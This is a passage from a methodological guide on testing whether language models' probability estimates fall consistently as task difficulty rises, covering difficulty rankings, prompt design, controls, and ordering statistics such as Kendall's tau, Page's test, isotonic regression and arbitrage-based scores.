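The ranking also makes good and bad estimators look more alike. Consider a second model that gets 90% of pairs right, with mistakes unrelated to the ranking's. It will agree with the ranking when both are right or both are wrong:

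0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Its true accuracy is ten points below perfect, but its test score is only six points below the perfect model's 80%.

Comparing two difficulty measures of the same kind gives an estimate of the highest correlation a perfect estimator could reach with either one. Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four and ranked the problems by difficulty with each group. The two rankings correlated at 0.519 on HARP and 0.849 on E2H-AMC. If each ranking reflects the true difficulty for models in general plus its own unrelated noise, the correlation between the rankings is the product of their correlations with the true difficulty. If the two groups are also equally good, each ranking's correlation with the true difficulty is the square root of the correlation between the rankings. A perfect estimator of true difficulty would therefore correlate with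 a four-model ranking at only 0.72 on HARP and 0.92 on E2H-AMC.

Using all eight models reduces the noise. A standard formula for doubling the length of a test, 2r / (1 + r), raises 0.519 to 0.68, and its square root gives a cap of 0.83. The same calculation gives 0.96 for E2H-AMC. (These formulas are for ordinary correlations and are only approximate for ranks. The HARP cap may also be slightly generous, since the median over all 35 ways of splitting the models was 0.463, which gives a cap of 0.80.)

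The caps help to interpret the weak agreement with human difficulty. On HARP, dividing the agreement of 0.354 by the cap of 0.83 gives 0.43, so the choice of models explains only a small part of the gap. The rest must come from noise in the human labels or from real differences between what people and models find hard. Only an exact ranking would remove the cap, such as the one a life table gives for the chances of surviving to each age, and tasks for AI agents rarely have one.

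### Testing the premise

The tester can check whether real success rates fall as the ranked difficulty rises by running the tested model several times on a sample of tasks, under the conditions its estimates assume. The tester then groups the tasks by difficulty and compares the groups' success rates. Counting how many individual pairs of tasks are in the expected order also gives a rough estimate of the cap. The check needs outcomes, but only for the sampled tasks.

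On Cybench, the premise holds reasonably well between groups of tasks with different first solve times. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that most attempts at tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes succeeded, and that none of their eight models solved anything longer without step-by-step guidance. Later results are more informative because they include partial success. Murray and colleagues cite figures showing that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 99% of tasks under 21 minutes, 50% of those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of those over 90 minutes.

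These figures support comparing a five-minute task with a five-hour one. They give much less support for comparing a 30-minute task with a 60-minute one, since both are in the middle group and the 50% average doesn't show which tasks the model failed. Murray and colleagues warn that a model which solves a 40-minute task may well fail some shorter ones. The 2024 results also can't be used to order a one-hour task and a 24-hour task, because every model failed both. The same problem arises when a model solves every task.

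When tasks vary widely in length, a ranking of their difficulty can look more accurate than it is among tasks of similar length, where accuracy matters. Peters fitted success curves to tasks from half a second to 25 hours long and found a fairly good fit for each model, but most of the task lengths were estimated with AI help, and each model tried each task only once. A trend could easily appear over that range even if the order among tasks of similar length were nearly random.

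The merged BountyBench ranking does much worse on this check. The best agent that Murray and colleagues knew of had solved five of the 47 tasks, with up to three attempts at each. If the ranking tracked difficulty for that agent, those five should be near the easy end, but they were at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Their average position is 22.6, while five tasks picked at random would average 24. Equivalently, a solved task ranks as easier than an unsolved one in 53% of possible pairs, against 50% for a random ranking. These results provide almost no evidence that the ranking works, though five successes are too few to prove that it is useless.

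This directly affects the risk estimates. To turn the five successes into a single capability level, Murray and colleagues added up the positions of the solved tasks in the ranking, which gives 113. They then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than 113. The first 14 positions add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. It had actually solved two of those and three tasks ranked well beyond task 14.

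## How should the questions be put to the model?

A model can pass an ordering test when given all the tasks in one message and fail when given them one at a time. So besides having a good difficulty ranking, the tester has to specify the constraint, write the questions, decide what varies between them, collect repeated answers and add controls.

### Fix the constraint before asking

The first step is to write down which of two estimates should be no higher than the other, and why. The direction is easy to get wrong because it reverses when the question is about an attacker whose AI can solve the task, rather than about the model's own success. A tester who looked at the answers first could find a reason for either direction.

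The question also has to specify the quantity to be estimated. Lorenz and Fritz gave models a worksheet that listed a 30% chance that a victim pays a ransom and an average payment of $550,000 among those who pay. Human experts had taken the question to be about the $550,000, but on each of two models, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. When the researchers reworded the question to specify the quantity, every estimate for the weakest AI was within 6% of $550,000.

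One model's misreading showed up only in its reasoning traces, not in its written explanations. Running a small pilot and reading the reasoning, where the provider shows it, is therefore worthwhile. If a model misreads only some of the questions, the result can look just like a violation.

### Change one fact at a time

A minimal pair is two questions that differ in a single fact. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and made ten variants of each, changing the seriousness of the arrest charge or the number of earlier crimes but not the demographic details. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was made worse. Because nothing else in the record changed, other differences between suspects can't explain this result.

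*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's earlier answer affects its next one. It uses even closer pairs of conversations, which differ in exactly one token, the "Yes" or "No" that the researchers inserted as the model's earlier answer.

Tasks of different difficulty usually differ in other ways too. A ten-hour task may have a longer description than a ten-minute one, more technical vocabulary and a different topic. A model could then pass the test by giving lower probabilities to longer descriptions, without judging difficulty. To prevent this, the tester can use the same mix of topics at every difficulty level and edit the descriptions to a similar length and style. The tester can also write two versions of one task and add a requirement to one of them.

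*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) cautions that telling a model to assume something changes its instructions and its available choices, so the model may interpret the question differently. It is therefore better to compare "the attacker is skilled" with "the attacker is unskilled" than with a prompt that doesn't mention skill.

### Keep the difficulty label out

If the prompt includes how long a task took people, such as ten hours, the model can rank its estimate correctly against those for other tasks without using the task description. The test then measures whether the model uses the label and associates longer times with tasks that are usually harder. That can be useful, but it doesn't show that the model can judge the difficulty of an unlabelled task.

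Difficulty labels can be less obvious than a solve time, such as the word "beginner" in a title or the higher points a competition may award for harder tasks. When Liu and colleagues asked models to estimate human solve times, their prompts included details such as the competition a task came from, and reference tasks covering the expected range of difficulty. This is sensible when the aim is a good estimate in minutes, but in an ordering test it would reveal part of the answer.

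The model may also have memorized a published benchmark during training. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this by asking two models to state the success rates of AI agents on Cybench from memory. The answers were off by 18.9 and 13.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 points when the prompts included descriptions and other agents' results. Memory alone therefore couldn't explain the good estimates. A tester can do the same with solve times by giving the model only the name of each task and asking how long it took people.

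### Ask separately or together?

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. Four basic ranges combine into 14 events, many of which contain others. The researchers measured incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee, as in the World Cup example.

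When each question went to a fresh session, the guaranteed profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar staked. When all 14 questions went into one message, the profit fell almost to zero, roughly what rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its opposite also reduced the profit, but pairing events with a weaker logical connection increased it. Andrews and Sarkar tried these groupings only on GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most coherent of their 15 models when the questions were asked separately. The profit against the least coherent was about 20 cents per dollar.

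Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with three other models. They checked whether probabilities added up correctly, whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability, and whether an event got no higher a probability than a broader event that contains it. When the questions were asked in separate chats, more than half of the cases failed for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked in a single chat, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The drop is large, though the percentages are rough because each rule had only ten cases.

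The two designs answer different questions:

- **Separate questioning** tests whether estimates from unrelated conversations are in order without help.
- **Joint questioning** tests whether the model can put its estimates in order when it can compare them.

A model given 30 tasks together can sort them first and then assign decreasing probabilities. Correctly ordered estimates therefore show that it can rank the tasks, but not that its estimates would stay in order if 30 users each asked about one task. Filbry and colleagues suggest that models have learned the elementary rules of probability but lack a set of beliefs that stays the same from one conversation to the next.

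The better design depends on how people will use the estimates. An analyst who fills in a whole risk table in one session needs estimates that are coherent when the model gives them together. A system that asks a model about each incoming task, to decide whether to hand it over to a person, needs estimates that are correctly ordered even when the model gives them separately. If the use is unclear, testers can run both versions, because the joint one adds few calls.

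A tester can also ask the questions one after another in the same conversation. Lorenz and Fritz describe keeping or resetting the history as a trade-off between coherence and independence from earlier answers. If the first estimate is far too high, the later ones may also be too high but still in the right order. Andrews and Sarkar found that even adding an irrelevant number to the prompt, in the sentence "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," made the estimates less coherent.

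Questions should be in random order whenever the model can see more than one. Otherwise, if they run from easy to hard, a model that lowers its estimate a little each time will pass the test. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had models rate each task on several qualities, such as effort and ability, in random order, except that confidence always came last so that it couldn't influence the other ratings. The ratings were much the same when the models gave them one at a time, so asking for them together doesn't always matter. But this finding may not apply to tests of ordering, because the ratings were for different qualities of one task, which don't have to follow any particular order.

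### Repeat and reword the questions

A single answer might be a fluke, so the tester should ask each question several times in fresh conversations and average the answers. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model picks its next token. At zero, the answers vary little, which may make the model look more certain than it is. To see the variation, the tester should use the temperature at which the model will be deployed. Andrews and Sarkar note that their providers of GPT-5.6 and Claude models did not accept a temperature setting. In that case, the tester can only use the default and report it.

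Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers doesn't remove errors that the model makes every time. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times at temperature 1, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, so averaging improved coherence only modestly.

Rewording is a tougher test of stability. Fluri and colleagues wrote three paraphrases of each of 104 forecasting questions and recorded the largest gap between the answers to each question. For GPT-4 in 2023, this gap averaged 13 percentage points. If such a model gives a 25-minute task 70% and a two-hour task 65%, the difference means little, because rewording could easily move either estimate by more than five points. A tester comparing two estimates should check that their difference exceeds the typical gap between two wordings, rather than the largest gap among several, which tends to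 grow with the number of paraphrases.

When rewording a question shifts a model's estimate, part of the shift may come from chance. Matta and colleagues found that sampled confidence, based on 16 answers per prompt, differed by an average of 16 points between two wordings of the same question. But if a model gives a certain answer exactly half the time, two sets of 16 answers to an identical prompt would differ by 14 points on average. The tester should therefore compare the shift from rewording a prompt with the shift from repeating it unchanged.

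A small shift isn't always a good sign either. In the same study, stated probabilities moved by only 2.5 points because nearly all of them were close to 0 or 100%. This crowding, called saturation, hides both the effect of wording and differences in difficulty. Matta and colleagues argue that when estimates use the whole scale and change little under rewording but still break a logical ordering, the problem is probably in the model's beliefs rather than the measurement.

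Some testers also vary the persona, the role that the prompt asks the model to play. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's comparisons, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. Using five personas is therefore more like rewording the question five times than like asking five independent experts. Both sides of a comparison should use the same persona. When the question is about the model's own success, using no persona is safer, since a model playing a malware analyst might estimate the analyst's chances instead of its own.

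### Controls that should fail and controls that should pass

Some controls remove information that the model needs. If the estimates stay in order anyway, something else is producing the order. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Guessing near the average success rate of the agents shown would produce a negative correlation, because leaving out a strong agent lowers that average and leaving out a weak one raises it. Such a control won't always give a correlation of zero, so the tester should work out in advance what guessing would produce.

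For a difficulty test, the tester can replace each description with neutral text of the same length on the same topic. Any order that remains must come from length, topic or a leaked label. In another control, the tester shows the solve times but shuffles them among the tasks. If the estimates follow the shuffled times, the model is relying on the label, so a pass with true labels is little evidence of how well it judges the tasks themselves. Relying on the label isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model has no reason to think it is false.

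Other controls should pass if the method works at all. One removes the last required step of a task. If the full task is to convert a data file and plot the results, the shorter version is only to convert the file. By the containment rule, the model should give the shorter version at least as high an estimate. Removing a step is safer than supplying the answer to the first step, which can lower a coherent model's confidence.

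Asking for the chance of *failure* is also useful, because those estimates should rise with difficulty. If they still fall, the model may be giving smaller numbers to longer or more technical descriptions, whether the question is about success or failure.

### A full design for 30 tasks

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model lowers its estimates of its own success as software tasks get harder. The tester could draw tasks from the 170 that Liu and colleagues took from METR, which come with human completion times. The tester picks six tasks at each of five levels, with human times of about 1 minute, 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 2 hours and 10 hours. The wide gaps make the difficulty ranking less likely to be wrong. Each level has two tasks from each of the same three topics, and the tester edits all the descriptions to a similar length.

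The constraint, written down in advance, is that average estimates should not rise from one level to the next. Each prompt contains, in this order:

1. The agent's tools and time limit, which are the same for every task.
2. The task description, without a title, points value or solve time.
3. A question about the probability that an agent built on this model will complete the task in one attempt.
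4. An instruction to reply with only a number from 0 to 100, to one decimal place, which reduces ties from rounding.

The tester words the question in three ways: what the probability of success is, how likely the agent is to complete the task, and how many of 100 identical attempts would succeed. Every call starts a fresh conversation.

| Condition | Questions | Expected result | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
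| Separate | 30 tasks × 3 wordings × 5 repeats | The main test | 450 |
| Together | All 30 tasks in one message; 3 wordings × 5 random orders | Order at least as good as when separate | 15 |
| Last step removed | 10 tasks × 3 wordings × 5 repeats | Estimates no lower than for the full task | 150 |
| Chance of failure | 10 tasks × 3 wordings × 5 repeats | Order reverses | 150 |
| Neutral text | 30 tasks × 1 wording × 5 repeats | Order disappears | 150 |
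| True solve times shown | 30 tasks × 1 wording × 5 repeats | Any gain over no label comes from the label | 150 |
| Shuffled solve times shown | 30 tasks × 1 wording × 5 repeats | Shows how far estimates follow the label | 150 |
| **Total** | | | **1,215** |

Lorenz and Fritz spent about $530 on 3,715 calls to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, or 14 cents per call. At that rate, the whole design would cost about $170. Sampled confidence would cost far more, because the model would have to attempt each task many times to produce one estimate.

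The tester should repeat calls that fail for technical reasons but count refusals at each difficulty level. If the model refuses mostly hard tasks, the hard tasks that remain may no longer represent their level.

Suppose the separate estimates average 93%, 88%, 84%, 60% and 25% from the easiest level to the hardest, and changing the wording typically moves a level's average by six points. The drops of 24 and 35 points after the 25-minute level are much too large for wording to explain. Wording could explain the drops of five and four points among the shorter tasks, so the tester should check whether they appear under each wording. The three wordings of a task don't count as three independent tasks. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which likewise uses three wordings per item, keeps each item's wordings together when calculating confidence intervals.

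## Which statistics measure agreement with an ordering?

Suppose a model estimates the chances of success on five tasks, ordered from easiest to hardest, as 0.80, 0.70, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.45. The estimates shouldn't rise as the tasks get harder, but they rise twice. Whether this counts as a good result depends largely on the statistic. By one common measure, half the comparisons between adjacent tasks are wrong, and by another, the agreement is 0.8 out of a possible 1.

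### Counting violations and measuring their size

Five tasks form ten pairs. The harder task has the higher estimate in two of them (tasks 2 and 3, and tasks 4 and 5), so the violation rate over all pairs is 20%. Comparing only neighbouring tasks leaves four pairs with the same two violations, so the rate is 50%.

Neighbouring tasks in a difficulty ranking are the closest in difficulty, so they are the hardest to put in order, and the ranking itself is least reliable for them. Counting all pairs adds many easy comparisons, such as task 1 with task 5, so a model whose probability estimates follow difficulty only roughly can get a low violation rate over all pairs.

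Comparing only neighbours can also understate a large error. Suppose a second model answers 0.45, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.40. Only one of its four neighbouring pairs is reversed, compared with two for the first model. But it gives the easiest task a lower estimate than three harder ones, so three of its ten pairs are reversed. Instead of choosing one count, a tester with enough tasks can report separate violation rates for pairs one difficulty level apart, two levels apart and so on.

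Neither count measures how large the violations are. Both of the first model's reversals are 5 points, so its mean violation is 0.05. The second model's reversals are 35, 30 and 25 points, so its mean is 0.30. However, this mean rises if a model corrects its small reversals and keeps a large one. Averaging over all ten pairs, with zero for every pair in the right order, avoids this problem and gives the two models scores of 0.01 and 0.09.

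### Rank correlation

Kendall's tau subtracts the number of reversed pairs from the number of correctly ordered pairs, and divides by the total:

τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

Without ties, tau contains the same information as the violation rate over all pairs, which is (1 − τ)/2.

Spearman's rho uses positions instead of pairs. Rank the five estimates from highest to lowest, and the tasks take positions 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4 instead of 1 to 5. Write d for the difference between a task's actual and expected positions. Four tasks are out by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and with n tasks and no ties

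ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

Spearman's rho squares the differences in rank, so it penalizes one task that is far out of place more than several that are slightly out. If the estimates, from the easiest task to the hardest, were 0.70, 0.80, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.40, two pairs would still be reversed and tau would still be 0.6, but rho would fall to 0.7 because the easiest task would be two places too low.

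Fluri and colleagues turn rho into a violation score, (1 − ρ)/2, which runs from 0 for the expected order to 1 for its reverse. The five tasks score 0.1. They used this score on 50 questions about quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record, with forecasts for five years between 2025 and 2040. They called a violation "strong" if it scored above 0.2. That threshold is quite lenient with five forecasts, because swapping the first and third forecasts in the expected order gives exactly 0.2, which doesn't count as strong even though a world record can't get slower.

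Neither correlation measures the size of the gaps between estimates. A model that answered 0.52, 0.50, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.49 would get the same tau and rho as the first model, although its estimates for the easiest and hardest tasks barely differ.

### Ties, rounding and saturation

Suppose the first model can only give estimates in multiples of 0.25. Its five estimates become 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50. Six pairs are in the right order, four are tied and none is reversed, so the violation rate has dropped from 20% to zero without the model learning anything. Rounding turned both violations and two correctly ordered pairs into ties.

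Whether tau notices depends on the version:

- Tau-a keeps all ten pairs in the denominator and gives (6 − 0)/10 = 0.6, the same as before rounding.
- Tau-b adjusts the denominator for ties and gives 0.77.
- Goodman and Kruskal's gamma drops tied pairs altogether and gives a perfect 1.

Spearman's rho assigns tied estimates the average of the positions they share, and here it equals 0.87. The violation score is then about 0.07, although none of the rounded estimates breaks a constraint that allows equality. So a score based on rho penalizes ties as well as violations. If a model gives every task the same estimate, rho, tau-b and gamma are all undefined because they require dividing zero by zero. Software may then leave that set of questions out of the average, which hides the model's least informative answers.

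The simplest protection is to report three counts: correct, reversed and tied.

Saturation causes the same problem at the ends of the scale. If the five estimates were compressed to 0.990, 0.988, 0.989, 0.982 and 0.983, their order would stay the same, and so would the violation counts and both correlations. But the mean violation would fall from 5 percentage points to 0.1. If the model then answered in whole percentages, it would give 99, 99, 99, 98 and 98, and the violations would become ties. A low mean violation can therefore come from good ordering or from a model that gives estimates near 100% for everything.

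### How little five tasks prove

Five different estimates can be arranged in 120 orders. If the model assigned its estimates to the tasks at random, each order would be equally likely, so we can count how many agree with the expected ordering at least as well as the observed one does.

| Reversed pairs | Orders with exactly this many | This many or fewer | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
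| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 9 | 14 | 11.7% |

A random order would do at least as well as the first model about one time in nine. The model would have to reverse no more than one of the ten pairs for that probability to fall below the conventional 5% level.

A random order has a 6.7% chance of reaching a Spearman's rho of 0.8 or more (8 of the 120 possible orders) and a 77.5% chance of having two or fewer violations among neighbouring tasks (93 of 120). Two or fewer violations are therefore almost no evidence of a trend. The tester should pick the statistic in advance, since trying several and reporting the best one makes a chance result more likely to look convincing.

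Chance agreement quickly becomes less likely as the number of tasks grows. With ten tasks and the same share of reversed pairs (9 of 45), a random order would agree at least this well less than 1% of the time. But beating a random order shows only that the estimates have some relation to difficulty, which a model could achieve just by separating trivial tasks from impossible ones.

### Trend tests

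When the tasks come in difficulty levels, two standard tests extend this comparison with chance.

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test is for independent groups, such as six different tasks at each of five levels. It compares every task with every task at a different level and counts the pairs in the expected order, with a tie counting as half. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the count expected if the levels didn't differ. With n tasks in total and nᵢ at level i, this is

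E(J) = (n² − Σnᵢ²) / 4

If each of the five tasks is treated as its own level, J is 8 against an expected 5. The usual method is to divide the excess by its standard deviation (2.04 here) and look up the result (1.47) on the normal curve. This gives a probability of 7.1%, which is too low for these five tasks, since the exact probability is 11.7%. SAS also provides an exact version of the test, and its formula for the standard deviation corrects for ties.

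If the model answered each task several times, the tester should average those answers first so that each task contributes one number to the test.

Page's test is for repeated measures, where every level appears in each of several matched sets. For example, a tester might write four base tasks and make five versions of each, from easy to hard. SciPy, a scientific software library, describes the calculation in its documentation:

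1. Rank the estimates within each set.
2. Add up the ranks at each level.
3. Multiply each total by the rank expected for that level.
4. Add the products to get L.

Suppose all four sets happen to have the estimates of the five-task example. From hardest to easiest, the ranks in each set are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, and the expected ranks are 1 to 5. Each set contributes

1×2 + 2×1 + 3×4 + 4×3 + 5×5 = 53

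so L is 212. Random ranks would give 180 on average with a standard deviation of 10, which puts the result 3.2 standard deviations above chance. By the normal approximation, the probability of that is about 0.07%. (SciPy warns that the approximation isn't very accurate for tables this small and calculates exact probabilities instead. Those don't adjust for ties, so with tied estimates they may be somewhat too high.)

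The sets can be different tasks, different models, or repeated answers from one model to the same five questions. With repeated answers, a significant result shows only that the model consistently gives some of those five questions higher estimates than others. It doesn't show whether the model would order new tasks correctly.

### "No trend" is not the opposite of "the order holds"

In the Page example, the evidence for a trend became overwhelming even though the model got the same two neighbouring pairs wrong in every set. This can happen because the test's null hypothesis is that all levels have the same average. The alternative is that the averages follow the expected order with at least one real difference, but rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't prove that the whole order holds.

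Stadler (2017), in *The Page test is not a trend test*, shows this with simulated data. He made tables with ten levels and four replications in which the first level always ranked lowest, as expected, and the other nine were in random order. Page's test was significant at the 5% level in about half of these tables, and in 88% when there were ten replications. In another simulation, the values jumped up after the third level and then fell at every later step, so at least six of the nine steps went the wrong way. The test still found a significant upward trend 99% of the time.

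The Jonckheere–Terpstra test can be just as easy to pass. With six tasks at each of five levels, there are 360 pairs of tasks from different levels, and on average 180 would be in the right order by chance. About 225 is enough for significance at the 5% level. A model could therefore get more than a third of the pairs wrong and still show a "significant trend".

Testing whether the order holds everywhere requires checking every step, and the test depends on which claim the tester wants to make. To claim that the estimates fall at every step, the tester needs convincing evidence of a drop at each one, so a single unclear step blocks the claim. To claim that the order fails somewhere, the tester assumes that it holds and looks for a rise too large for noise to explain. Five levels have four steps, which give four chances of a false alarm. A simple correction is to test each step at the 1.25%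 significance level instead of 5%.

Many results will support neither claim. In the earlier 30-task example, wording could explain the small drops among the shorter tasks but not the two large ones. The tester could therefore reject "no trend" but could not claim that the order holds everywhere.

### Isotonic regression

Another approach measures how far the estimates would have to move to satisfy the constraint. Isotonic regression finds the values that never rise with difficulty and have the smallest sum of squared differences from the original estimates. The standard method is called pooling adjacent violators. *Adaptive Monotone Shrinkage for Regression* (2015) describes it for a decreasing order like this one: the method goes through the list until two neighbours are in the wrong order, replaces both with their average, checks whether the average now conflicts with the value before it,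 and carries on.

For the five tasks, it works as follows:

1. 0.80 and 0.70 are in order.
2. 0.70 and 0.75 are not, so both become 0.725. This is still below 0.80, so nothing before it has to change.
3. 0.725 and 0.40 are in order.
4. 0.40 and 0.45 are not, so both become 0.425, which is below 0.725.

The result is 0.80, 0.725, 0.725, 0.425, 0.425.

The backward check is needed when an average creates a new conflict. With estimates of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80, the last two average 0.65, which is higher than the 0.60 before them, so all three merge at 0.633. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) describes this as merging pairs recursively into blocks that share one estimate. It also includes weights, so a tester can count tasks with more repeated answers more heavily. *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (2024) notes that the method's running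 time grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

The sum of squared differences between the original and fitted values measures the total disagreement with the order. For the first model it is 0.0025, since the fit moves four estimates by 0.025 each. The second model gives the easiest task 0.45, so the fit sets four of its estimates to 0.675, and the sum is 0.0725, 29 times as large. The count of neighbouring violations ranked the two models in the opposite order.

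The fitted values don't show which estimate was wrong. For the second model, the procedure lowers three reasonable-looking estimates to accommodate one strange one. The procedure also assumes that the difficulty ranking is correct. If it is, the adjusted estimates can be more accurate than the originals, but if the third task is easier for the model than the second, pooling removes a correct distinction.

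### The noise floor

Even a model with perfectly ordered beliefs will produce some violations if its answers vary. The noise floor is the violation rate that this variation alone would cause.

Suppose a model's true sampled confidence is 0.8 on an easy question and 0.7 on a hard one. "True" here means the share it would reach with unlimited samples. The tester draws 16 answers to each. Let E and H be the numbers of answers that match the given answer on the easy and the hard question. If the answers are independent, both counts follow the binomial distribution. For the hard question,

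P(H = k) = C(16, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁶⁻ᵏ

where C(16, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 16 answers match. The pair comes out reversed whenever E is smaller than H, and tied whenever they are equal:

P(reversed) = Σₖ P(H = k) × P(E < k) ≈ 0.19

P(tied) = Σₖ P(H = k) × P(E = k) ≈ 0.13

So about 19% of such pairs look like violations and another 13% are ties, even though the model orders every pair correctly, because 16 answers are a coarse measurement. On average, the easy question gets only 1.6 more matching answers than the hard one (12.8 against 11.2), while the standard deviation of that difference is about 2.4, from √(16 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.21).

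More samples lower the floor, though slowly at first. With 64 answers per question, about 8% of these pairs are reversed, and with 256, fewer than 1% are. The floor also rises as the true values get closer. If both are 0.75, which the constraint allows, 16 answers per question produce a reversal about 42% of the time, so a test with many questions of similar difficulty can have a very high floor.

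To find the floor for a whole test, the tester needs a set of true values that respects the order, and the isotonic fit is a convenient choice. Suppose the five estimates in the example were sampled confidences from 20 answers each. If the true values are the fitted ones (0.80, 0.725, 0.725, 0.425 and 0.425), sampling noise reverses about 1.4 of the ten pairs on average. The observed number is two, so there is little reason to think that the model has any tasks out of order. This floor is somewhat high, because the fit makes the true values of tasks 2 and 3 exactly equal, and likewise those of tasks 4 and 5.

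The tester has to measure the spread of a model's stated probabilities by repeating the question, because they don't follow the binomial formula. A model may answer 70% every time, or give answers ranging from 50% to 90%.

### Separating noise from stable violations

Suppose repeated answers to each of two questions have a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between the two averages, with r answers to each question, then has a standard deviation of

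10 × √(2/r)

With five answers each, the standard deviation is 6.3 points, so a 5-point reversal could easily be noise. With 50 answers each, it is 2 points, and the same reversal would be 2.5 standard deviations from zero.

A simple alternative is to split the repeats in half, list the violations in the first half, and count how many recur in the second. A stable violation nearly always recurs. If a pair with true confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 is reversed in the first half, the chance that it is reversed again in a second set of 16 answers is only about 19%. Measuring violations on the second half also corrects for selection, because the reversals that look largest in the first half are partly due to noise, which exaggerates their size.

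Fluri and colleagues took the median of several runs to reduce noise and then checked how much remained. For their test of whether rewording a question changes the forecast, they asked the identical question four times instead of four rewordings of it. Random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

Repeats only show how stable the model is on the chosen tasks. Whether the result would hold for other tasks of the same kind is a separate uncertainty, and asking the same 30 questions a thousand times won't reduce it. A bootstrap over tasks estimates it:

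1. Draw 30 tasks at random from the 30 in the test, each with all its repeats and wordings. Put each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the statistic, leaving out any comparison of a task with itself.
3. Do this 1,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the tasks come in fixed difficulty levels, the tester can bootstrap within each level, so that every resample has the same number of tasks per level. Bao and colleagues calculate the intervals for their rank correlations from 1,000 such resamples. Where several models answered the same problem, they keep all the responses to it together. They also caution that results from several models on shared problems aren't independent confirmations. With five tasks the bootstrap is of little use, since there are only 126 distinct resamples.

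Thirty tasks form 435 pairs, but these pairs are not independent observations because many of them share a task. One misjudged task can put up to 29 pairs in the wrong order, and all three of the second model's violations come from one bad estimate for the easiest task. If a model put 30 tasks in random order, its violation rate would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Treating the pairs as independent gives 2.4 points, which makes the result look more than twice as precise as it is.

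### Guaranteed profit

Paleka and colleagues propose two scores that depend on where on the probability scale a violation occurs. They object that with simple differences, a gap in the middle of the scale counts the same as an equal gap near zero, although 1% and 6% differ much more as forecasts than 50% and 55% do.

Their arbitrage metric builds on the trader's guaranteed profit in the World Cup example. At fixed prices this profit would be unlimited for any violation at all, because the trader could repeat the same bet forever. So the metric imagines a market whose prices move as the trader buys and sells. The trader moves the price of each event i from the model's estimate Fᵢ to a new price pᵢ, and receives

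- ln pᵢ − ln Fᵢ if the event happens,
- ln(1 − pᵢ) − ln(1 − Fᵢ) if it does not.

The total may be positive for some outcomes and negative for others. The metric considers the worst outcome that is logically possible, and assumes the trader chooses the prices that make this worst case as good as possible:

V = max over prices of (min over possible outcomes of total profit)

If the estimates are coherent, the best the trader can do is to leave the prices alone, and V is zero.

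Take an event with estimate a that is contained in another with estimate b, so that a should be no higher than b. Paleka and colleagues solve this case numerically, but for a single pair the definition reduces to a formula that they derive for two questions with the same meaning. If a is higher than b, then

V = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

This works because the trader does best by setting both prices to the same value between b and a. The profit is then the same whether both events happen or neither does. If only the broader event happens, both bets pay off and the trader earns more.

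V is 0.010 for the World Cup estimates of 50% for winning and 40% for surviving the group stage. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is at least 0.01, so a ten-point reversal in the middle of the scale only just fails. They chose that cut-off to match a forecaster who gives the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

The metric applies to tasks 2 and 3 only if one contains the other. If task 3 is task 2 with an extra required step, the estimates of 0.75 and 0.70 give V = 0.003, which passes easily. The trader would set both prices to 0.726, almost the same as the value from isotonic regression. A reversal of the same size between estimates of 0.06 and 0.01 gives V = 0.022, about seven times as much, and fails. If the two tasks are unrelated, V is zero whatever the estimates are, because the model might solve the harder task and fail the easier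 one, in which case the trader could lose money.

Since every violation becomes an amount of money, a tester can add up the results of quite different checks. However, the score is sensitive to estimates near 0 or 1, where the logarithm changes fast. A model that rounds 0.4% down to zero could produce an enormous score, so the tester needs to adjust estimates of exactly 0 or 1 before calculating it.

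### The noise-scaled score

Their frequentist metric asks how large a violation is compared with a standard amount of noise. It imagines a forecaster who simulates the world n times and reports the share of simulations in which the event happens. Such an estimate of a true probability p has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For an ordering with a higher than b, the score is

v = (a − b) / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

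and it is zero if the pair is in the right order. The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both estimates are at the ends of the scale.

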